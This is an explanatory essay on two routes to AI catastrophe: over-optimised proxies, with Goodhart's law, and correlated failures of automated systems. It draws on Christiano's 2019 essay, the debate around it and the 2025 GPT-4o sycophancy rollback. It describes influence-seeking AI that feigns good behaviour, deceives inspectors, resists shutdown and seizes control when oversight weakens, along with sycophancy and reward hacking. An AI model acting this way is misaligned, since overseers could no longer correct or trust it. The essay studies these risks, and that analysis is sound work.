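# How Advanced AI Could Fail Catastrophically: Over-Optimised Proxies and Correlated Failures of Automated Systems

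## The two pathways and the terms needed to compare them

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe several ways it could lead to a catastrophe. The most familiar centres on a single hostile machine, but two others don't require one. In one, capable systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a sales figure, a test score or a user's rating, until the stand-ins no longer match what people want and people have lost control of the result. In the other, many automated systems that a society depends on fail, or start pursuing other goals, at about the same time, and people cannot repair the damage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both in a 2019 essay, and later lists of AI scenarios usually include them.

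### The main routes to catastrophe

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to compare five scenarios, including a war between humans that AI makes worse. The list below draws on their descriptions of the other four in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The route by competition comes from AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI.

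- Misuse: a person, a group or a state deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen.
- Takeover by a single system: one AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- Gradual pursuit of wrong measures: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
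- Simultaneous failure of many systems: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, so that people die out or lose all influence.
- Competition that displaces human control: firms and states hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so beat those who don't, and whatever competes well survives, even if nobody wanted it.

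The survey's version of simultaneous failure depends on influence-seeking systems, whose behaviour tends to preserve or enlarge their own control over events. The term describes how a system behaves, whether or not it has anything like desires. Automated systems can also fail together for much more ordinary reasons, such as a faulty software update, and engineers understand those reasons far better.

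*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks differently, sorting them by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursue goals that differ from human intentions) and systemic risk (harm arises from the way AI fits into larger social and economic systems). Wrong measures belong mostly under misalignment. Simultaneous failure falls partly under misalignment and partly under systemic risk. The scheme allows for this overlap, since Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes.

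### What counts as a catastrophe

People use the word "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper sets the threshold for a major AI-enabled terrorist incident at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. He and his co-authors took these figures from certain laws on frontier AI. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts in an MIT study of June 2026 used a much higher threshold of more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people.

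For comparing the two pathways, the higher bars are the useful ones. In ordinary terms, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of whole societies: deaths in the millions, the collapse of services that keep people alive, or the loss of people's power to run their own institutions. (A 2026 theorem on over-optimised rewards gives the word a narrower, mathematical sense.)

Failures differ in recoverability as well as size. Recoverability means whether people could restore a working society, and their control over it, after a failure. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 50 and 100 million people, but the societies it struck recovered. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for harm from which humanity never recovers its full potential, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists the forms this could take: extinction, lasting disempowerment,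 or a collapse too severe to recover from. Recoverability matters so much because nearly every safety practice, from aviation to medicine, improves by learning from accidents, and people can't learn from an accident if they never recover from it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes severity from permanence. Recovery may be possible after a terrible disaster, while a permanent loss of control could develop without any acute disaster. The death toll would therefore be a poor way to detect the wrong-measures pathway, which might never involve a sudden, visible failure. After a simultaneous failure, the toll might be clear, but it would be uncertain whether there was spare equipment, whether staff still knew how to do the work by hand, and whether anybody had the authority to switch the machines off.

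### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Schools, for example, use test scores as a proxy for learning, which is hard to observe. Optimisation pressure is how hard a person or system searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy. A head teacher who glances at the test results once a year applies little pressure, a school whose budget depends on them applies more, and a computer that tries millions of variations and keeps the best-scoring ones applies a great deal.

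AI developers often train a reward model to predict how much a human would approve of an answer, then use its scores to train another model. The predicted approval is a proxy for a good answer. Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a proxy after higher scores stop meaning better results. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

The economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the phrase covers at least four different mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, illustrated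 all four with basketball examples in *New paper* (2018).

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a coach picks basketball players by height. Height helps, but ability also depends on much else, so a coach who picks the tallest candidates is selecting partly for ability and partly for the gap between height and ability. In MIRI's example, the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse. Let the measured score be M = G + X, where G is the true goal and X is noise. If G and X are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the best estimate of G is half of M. A candidate who scores four points above average is then probably about two points better than average.

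*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to overcome, because a sensible forecaster can discount high scores by the right amount. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both can be true, because the discount corrects the coach's expectations but adds no information, so the coach still has only height to choose by.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A rule that held fairly well between five and seven feet fails at nine. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up and the earlier, milder results give little warning.

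In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without changing what it stands for. A boy who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. The correlation is real, but playing basketball does not make people taller. Intervening can also change a relationship that people had understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

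Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a different aim. Once players know that the coach selects for height, some will lie about theirs to get picked, which makes the measure worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, or how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If huge errors are not rare enough, a hard search for the highest score can turn up mostly errors, and searching further can make matters worse. Because the weak version only wastes effort, an argument from over-optimisation to catastrophe needs either the strong version or some reason why people could not abandon a measure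 that had stopped working.

### Why failures coincide

Engineers build in backups assuming they will not all fail at once. Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than independent failures would. Correlated failures have at least three sources.

A common cause is a single fault or shared component that makes several systems fail. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines such events as multiple failures from shared root causes. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), lecture notes from an MIT reliability course, gives everyday examples, such as a manufacturer shipping a defective replacement part that goes into every machine of a class, or a crew repeating a mistaken maintenance procedure on all of them. According to the notes, flaws in a common design or material are the hardest kind to anticipate and mitigate, and usually give no advance sign.

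AI encourages this kind of sharing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a monoculture in which hundreds of applications in hiring, lending and other fields rely on one model, so its errors appear in all of them together. Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems to, since models with similar training data or designs can share weaknesses.

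Contagion is a chain reaction set off by the failure of one component. Lecture notes from the Norwegian university NTNU call such failures cascading and distinguish them from common-cause failures. The components that fail later may have had nothing wrong with them. The standard example comes from finance, where losses at one institution bring down the next. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine the same pattern in a decentralised power grid controlled by AI, where one mistake leads to a widespread blackout.

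The remaining source of correlated failure is a shared motive to change behaviour. If drivers keep to the speed limit only because of cameras, they will all speed up soon after the cameras go off, even though no car has broken down and no driver has signalled to another. They all lose the same reason to behave well at the same moment. Influence-seeking AI systems could change their behaviour together in this way if they behaved well only while people were able to correct them. Varied designs are a natural remedy for a common cause, and barriers between systems are a natural remedy for contagion, but neither removes a motive that every system already has.

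Assuming that backups fail independently can greatly understate the risk that they all fail together. If ten backups each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If instead a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared event that disables all ten, that event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all ten fail together about 0.1% of the time. Each backup is as reliable as before, but total failure is 10¹⁷ times more likely. Adding an eleventh backup would make the independent figure a hundred times smaller but would not reduce the 0.1%, because the shared event would disable that backup too.

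Engineers call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it remains the default way to model common causes in industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508. It is crude because it assumes that a shared event disables the whole group, whereas a real one will sometimes disable only part of it, according to the MIT notes. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models that match for every pair of components but differ in how simultaneous failure grows with the size of the group. Similarly, measuring how often two AI systems err together does not establish how often fifty will.

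### Where the pathways meet

A single catastrophe could follow both pathways. If many developers train their models against the same flawed proxy and each model over-optimises it, the models all acquire the same weakness, and the proxy becomes a common cause of their failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how slow and sudden routes can influence each other: institutions that depend on AI may be less able to protect people from a catastrophe, and a catastrophe may speed up those institutions' loss of control.

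The relevant cases include stories about the future, accidents with ordinary software and controlled experiments, and we can compare them only if we ask the same questions about each. What did people or machines measure, and how far was it from what people wanted? What did the failing systems have in common, whether a model, a supplier, a market or a motive? Who noticed the failure, and did the official measure help or mislead them? What stopped it? If an engineer stopped it by restarting the machines, or a regulator by closing a market, could they still act if the failure were a hundred times larger?

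## Paul Christiano's 2019 account of slow loss of control and sudden breakdown

In March 2019, Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The essay describes what he thought would probably go wrong if researchers fail to achieve intent alignment, the property of an AI system that tries to do what its operators want. Part I, "going out with a whimper", covers the gradual pursuit of wrong measures, and Part II, "going out with a bang", covers the simultaneous failure of many systems. He did not present these worries as new or give probabilities for them, though he published estimates in later years.

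Both parts assume that AI has spread fairly widely through the economy and government before catastrophe occurs. Christiano thought such wide use became less likely the faster AI progressed. With very fast progress, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside one AI laboratory, and the failure to look more like the familiar story of a single hostile machine. Slower progress would make the problems milder, but he was still scared of a transition that took several years.

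Even the slow part might be short. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano said that about a year might pass between people losing the ability to steer society and machines taking over outright. He had written at length about that period because he thought it was the last in which people could still prevent the outcome.

### Part I: getting what we can measure

Trial and error works well when results are quick and measurable. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because that depends on what kind of society she would help create and whether Bob would want it. No quick test can answer that, so the helper has to understand why the advice is good. Christiano gives several similar contrasts, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing it, and raising someone's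 reported satisfaction versus helping them live a good life.

Machine learning automates trial and error. Software tries a huge number of strategies, or predicts how well each would score, and keeps the best. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen that preference. People would still discuss the future they wanted, but their reasoning would influence events less and less compared with systems improved by trial and error.

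People would try to direct these systems with proxies, and the proxies would work for a while. Corporations pursuing profit would serve consumers at first, but eventually the best remaining ways to raise profit would be manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would own shares in these corporations and try to use their gains to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, eventually by hiding their own failures and intimidating anyone who might complain. The police example is causal Goodhart, because the force changes the number of complaints without changing the amount of crime. The investors face something closer to adversarial Goodhart, since their advisers have aims of their own.

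Christiano expected people to succeed at first in repairing proxies that failed, by noticing abuses, improving the measures and banning the worst practices. As the economy grew more complicated, people would no longer be able to work out the repairs unaided and would hand that job to automated trial and error too. A system that repairs proxies needs a score of its own, perhaps the number of abuses that inspectors report, and this score is also a proxy. Eventually, millions of systems would work against large reforms that lowered their scores. This opposition explains why people might be unable to abandon a measure that had stopped working.

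Christiano doubted that there would ever be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would sense a problem and might back populist reforms, but these would be poorly aimed. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated opinion would be split, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time, and partly because the trouble would resemble familiar things like corporate lobbying. Some people would reasonably ask whether the machines' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

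### Whether AI would make an old problem worse

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve the Part I problem without special effort. He thought Christiano's story relied on human reasoning staying about as strong as it is now, whereas people could use better AI to improve it. He added that Christiano himself had been promoting this approach. The disagreement depends on whether developers can train a good adviser as easily as a good persuader. The example of Bob suggests they can't, because a persuader's success is visible on election day, while an adviser's may never be. But it doesn't show that the difficulty can't be overcome, and a modest improvement in human judgement might be enough to keep the repairs going.

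Tobias Baumann, who works on long-term risks, asked why advanced AI should make matters worse. He noted that human organisations already chase goals that are easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, or of choosing whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI does not have to favour measurable goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with the methods people actually use.

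*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, argues against Part I on historical grounds. It claims that people apply a new method widely, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Its example is the simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s and which made many optimisation problems practical to solve. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer produced. The first answer called for 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

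One reply was that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, while the systems in Part I act on their own. Another was that the story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has little historical precedent. Dantzig's error was also obviously absurd, whereas the failing system's results in Part I look good, because looking good raised its score.

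Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the scenario in the machine learning that firms had deployed by the end of 2019, and asked when signs should appear. One commenter offered bias in automated decisions as early evidence, since nobody knows how to measure fairness properly. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media algorithms push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. Neither example comes close to a loss of control, and the evidence was thin at a time when few people had used a chatbot trained on human approval.

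The critique's remaining objection is to giving measurability special attention. Machine learning also did badly where data were scarce, so one could just as easily tell a story in which microeconomics, which has abundant data, advances much faster than macroeconomics, which has at most a few hundred yearly figures for a country's output. A commenter replied that the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved. He expected systems to learn to do what people mean too, but thought this was the improvement most likely to fail.

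### How the slow failure could become permanent

Part I ends without extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if people can't reverse it. Sam Clarke, one of the researchers behind the survey of AI risk scenarios, examined this question in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). He proposed five mechanisms that could lock people in:

- Short-term incentives: a firm or government that refuses to use AI for its immediate targets loses customers, votes or territory to one that accepts it.
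- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems pay to keep regulators away.
- Ambiguity: the official figures look excellent, and critics have only a vague feeling that life could be better.
- Dependency: society can't function without the systems, and people have stopped learning the skills they would need to replace them.
- Opposition: the systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

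Incentives, capture and ambiguity mostly delay repair. Clarke used dependency and opposition to explain why the delay might never end. He compared dependency to people's reliance on electricity. If a study found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid and discredit the study, but they would probably not switch the power off.

His closest historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Each tribe that traded land for muskets and metal tools gained from the trade, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Relations with the British were fairly good at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. But in 1848 over 30% of New Zealand was sold for roughly NZ$225,000 in today's money, and more settlers kept arriving. Once the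 British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought. By 1872 they had much of the control over the country's future. The case illustrates how a series of trades, each sensible for the tribe that made it, can leave a whole people weaker. However, the British had their own interests from the start, so the parallel can't show that software would turn out to have any.

Clarke used CompStat as a smaller case of a proxy going wrong. American police departments use this system to track crime and police activity, and it affects officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crimes to keep the figures low. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. This closely matches Christiano's police example, except that researchers could learn the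 truth by interviewing the officers. Clarke feared that AI systems would be harder to question.

Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual people with them wouldn't necessarily make an institution more opaque. Clarke accepted this but worried that institutions made of AI might have a very different structure, which competition could make harder to understand. Shah agreed that this was possible. He thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and he found the New Zealand comparison apt.

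It is much less clear how bad the permanent state would be. Clarke listed possibilities ranging from gradual extinction to a world in which people live well, and better than today, but control only a small part of what humanity could have had. He thought Christiano meant a version of the milder outcome. Anyone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive at the time could reasonably find that world acceptable, so the case for calling it a catastrophe rests on the value of the lost control.

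A faster failure could make escape either more or less likely. Clarke suggested that if climate change had happened faster, people might have acted together sooner. With AI, people might not take any warning from a very slow failure seriously, but they might have no time to act on a warning from a very fast one. He guessed that faster was worse overall, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

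### Part II: why training might select influence-seeking systems

Christiano begins Part II by claiming that influence-seeking, where it appears, tends to spread through selection unless competitors or deliberate effort hold it back. He sees it in organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as well as in AI.

Machine learning searches through a vast number of policies, which are rules for turning observations into actions, and keeps those that perform well on the training objective. If some of these policies understand the world well enough to plan, one that seeks influence would have a reason to perform well, because people give more resources and responsibility to systems that do. Its training score would look the same as that of a policy that pursued the intended goal.

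Suppose a search covers 1,000 policies. Of these, 950 perform badly, 10 perform well because they pursue the intended goal, and 40 perform well because doing so gains them influence. Training that rejects every poor performer leaves 50 policies, 40 of which seek influence. If the 10 and 40 were swapped, only 10 of the 50 would seek influence. Selecting for performance doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds that perform well, so the argument depends on how common each kind is among the policies that the search reaches.

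Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce policies that seek influence rather than pursue the intended goal. One reason for concern is that a great many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes a policy gradually, so it might reach a policy that does roughly the right thing while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn a good score. But if that policy still understood the goal imperfectly, later training might improve its score just as well by making it slightly more influence-seeking as by correcting its goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

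Several readers questioned the mechanism. Erich Grunewald suspected it was circular, because training rewards high scores, not influence. Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that scoring well now would help it get paperclips later, so it would score well, and training would keep it. Training does not have to reward influence for this to happen.

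John Maxwell cited a real program that played a boat-racing game and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He argued that if performing well were the best way to gain influence, the program should have finished the race to win its makers' trust. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises through selection inside a system, and less about a system that seeks influence as a means to the goal its designers specified. Vlad Mikulik said more plainly that the goal on which training scores a system may differ from the goal the system pursues. The boat example is evidence that a badly chosen score produces bad behaviour, but it is a poor test of Part II, which concerns systems that understand far more about their situation than that program did.

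Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking may take more computation than just doing the job, so training that penalises wasted computation might partly suppress it. He was unsure whether this would still hold for much more capable systems.

Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to be hard to remove once they exist. If people give more power to systems that seem honest and helpful, then seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain power. Stricter tests can make things worse unless the testers are very careful, because an influence-seeking system will exploit whatever standard they use. He compared attempts to suppress these systems to an immune system, and argued that such attempts work only while the suppressor knows or understands something that its target does not. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, inspection will have to be automated too, and the automated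 inspectors may come to seek influence themselves.

### Correlated automation failure

In the early stages, influence-seeking systems would mostly gain influence by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might start to seize resources and resist being switched off. Such serious failures could alert people to the problem. But Christiano feared that if people were good at stopping small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones to persuade them to pursue a more thorough solution.

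Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at once. Such a failure could be more than an accident, because at that point influence-seeking systems would gain more by securing control over whatever remains after the catastrophe than by continuing to behave as intended.

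An example with invented numbers shows why many systems could stop behaving well at the same time. Suppose that continued good behaviour is worth 10 units of influence to a system, while seizing what it can is worth 50 if people fail to recover and shut it down, and nothing otherwise. If people have a 95% chance of recovering, seizing is worth 2.5 units on average, so the system behaves well. If a war cuts that chance to 70%, seizing is worth 15 units, more than good behaviour. The war changes the odds for every influence-seeking system, so many could switch without communicating.

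Christiano thought the failure would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society was already weak. A few systems would respond badly to the local shock and make it worse. Conditions would then move further from those in which other systems had trained, so these would fail too, and frightened people would make further mistakes. The cascade would include ordinary malfunction and contagion as well as the change of incentives, and people might not be able to tell them apart at the time. The difference would matter afterwards, because engineers can restart a machine that malfunctioned in strange conditions, but people probably could not remove the powerful influence-seeking systems that remained after Christiano's breakdown.

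Christiano also described a version without visible destruction. As armies, police forces and government offices become more automated, leaders might keep their titles while losing control of what these institutions do. A general might give an order that has no effect, and attempts to restore control might fail for the same reason.

### Military force and the end state

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thought Christiano's wording misled people. He argued that any AI that took over the future would have to control the means of force, which by then would probably mean robot armies, and that readers were missing this. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that had taken "influence" to mean the power to persuade people.

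Christiano agreed that the article had made this mistake, that he had described the end state badly, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He had meant control of the military to be a central example of influence. But he expected failure to come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there would be easier ways to fail than losing a war. He also stood by the scenario of a general whose orders go unanswered.

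Christiano conceded less about Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance systems that choose actions they predict will lead to videos human raters find acceptable. Shulman reminded him that he had described how such a system could tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve stages at which a weaker AI could notice signs of trouble. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He therefore imagined the most likely failures as near misses, in which people prevented the crude disasters but lost control in subtler ways.

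Shulman thought such halfway outcomes would not last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they had lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment, though people could manage if they could check its answers. If Shulman is right, the two parts are less separate, because the slow failure is mostly a brief stage before either recovery or takeover. Christiano later said that misaligned systems seeking power were the main way the Part I problem would become permanent.

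### Would the systems turn at the same time?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that influence-seeking systems would bring about the breakdown. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and help prevent it. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. Society might be unable to recover from that, but it is very unlikely, because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to hold each other to their promises.

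Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, answered by pointing to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. In his view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little beyond the power they already have. Influence-seeking AI systems might see more to gain, because they might expect people to take back control eventually or expect to capture human property in the confusion.

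The warlords show that a shared opportunity can be enough. But they emerged from a state that was already falling apart, which fits Christiano's expectation that a shock would come first. Their example doesn't show that healthy institutions would give way. Ngo replied that the question was whether enough systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe and gain from it while others opposed them. This seemed difficult to him if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. In the earlier calculation, whether humans could recover would depend on how many other systems misbehaved, so a system that acted too early would probably lose everything and alert people to the rest.

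Ngo later returned to the essay, found its account of the breakdown too vague to guide his expectations, and lowered his confidence in the scenario. The essay does not specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Christiano's 2021 story about competing automated firms is more concrete.

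### Robin Hanson's argument from economics

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about delegation. In Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), an agent is someone who works on behalf of another person, the principal. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can sometimes earn extra, called agency rent, and the principal may get less of what they wanted. Hanson thought it plausible that these losses are roughly proportional to the value of the work. If AI agents did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation but still gain overall.

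Hanson read Christiano as predicting that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up far worse off. He knew of nothing in the economic literature that supported this. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier or when agents can coordinate easily, but not simply because agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a child king who needs people to manage his kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off if he could choose from more capable candidates.

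Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied with historical examples of child kings. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Armstrong argued that the economic argument assumes courts and rivals strong enough to punish betrayal, and that powerful AI agents might escape both. One commenter objected that adult rulers also lose their thrones to advisers, so the examples prove little unless child rulers lose theirs more often.

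*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports Christiano's reply that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. He argued that AI systems would make people richer in absolute terms, much as China's growth makes Americans richer, but would also collect wealth and influence of their own through ordinary rents. People would lose later, when they no longer held most of the influence over the future, or if conflict broke out.

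Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 25% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. After about 26 years, the systems control half of all wealth, although people are three and a half times as rich as they were at the start. The rates are invented, but the example shows that Hanson's claim about gains from delegation and Christiano's claim about control can both be true.

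Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic literature offers little evidence for or against Christiano's story. They searched widely and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models also depend heavily on their assumptions, and they cover how much rent an agent can extract but not what it later does with its wealth. Competition might keep the rents small, since people can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another worker. After Wei Dai pressed them on this, they weakened their claim from saying that AI agents will earn some rents to saying that they could. Without rents or some other source of wealth, the systems would have little influence to build on, so Christiano's answer depends on the size of the rents, which nobody had measured.

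Hanson also argued that even if delegating to AI proved unusually dangerous, there was no reason to work on the problem long before anyone knew the details of the technology. He compared doing so to worrying about cars in the year 1000. That argument has lost much of its force, because researchers can now study working systems to learn how large the losses from delegation are. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how companies now build agents that navigate the internet and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, and analyses these agents using the economics and law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the same economics to groups in which one AI system assigns work to others and may receive deceptive reports from them.

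## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

In 2019, critics asked for real examples of the slow pursuit of wrong measures described in Part I of Christiano's essay, and its defenders had only weak ones. A better example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of its chatbot ChatGPT trained partly on users' approval, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Nobody lost control of an institution, but outsiders know a good deal about what each test measured and who had doubts, because OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake and journalists later interviewed its staff.

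### From release to withdrawal

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In a milder example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

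By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account OpenAI published that week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither account estimates how many of them used the faulty version. The number was probably lower, since the update was live for less than a week, but still large enough to make this one of the biggest releases of a misdirected AI system by then.

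### How users' ratings became a training signal

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. It can arise when the scores that train a chatbot partly reflect approval. OpenAI combined several scores, which it calls reward signals, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for its models, and whether users liked it.

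The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to use these ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The company believed that the new signal and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

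An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery every time it meets such a choice. A modest change in the weight given to ratings can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

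OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The staff who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, and blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolated the effect of such a weight. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to an answer, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed. In live tests, the chatbot with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0,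 and the chatbot with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

The same work produced a case of reward hacking. Users often left a heart when ending a conversation warmly. When optimised too strongly, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because warm goodbyes had accompanied satisfaction but adding one didn't make an answer more useful.

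Users can also give high ratings to conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. These were a small share of the total, but users gave them a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

### Why good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts

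OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but this update put the users themselves at risk.

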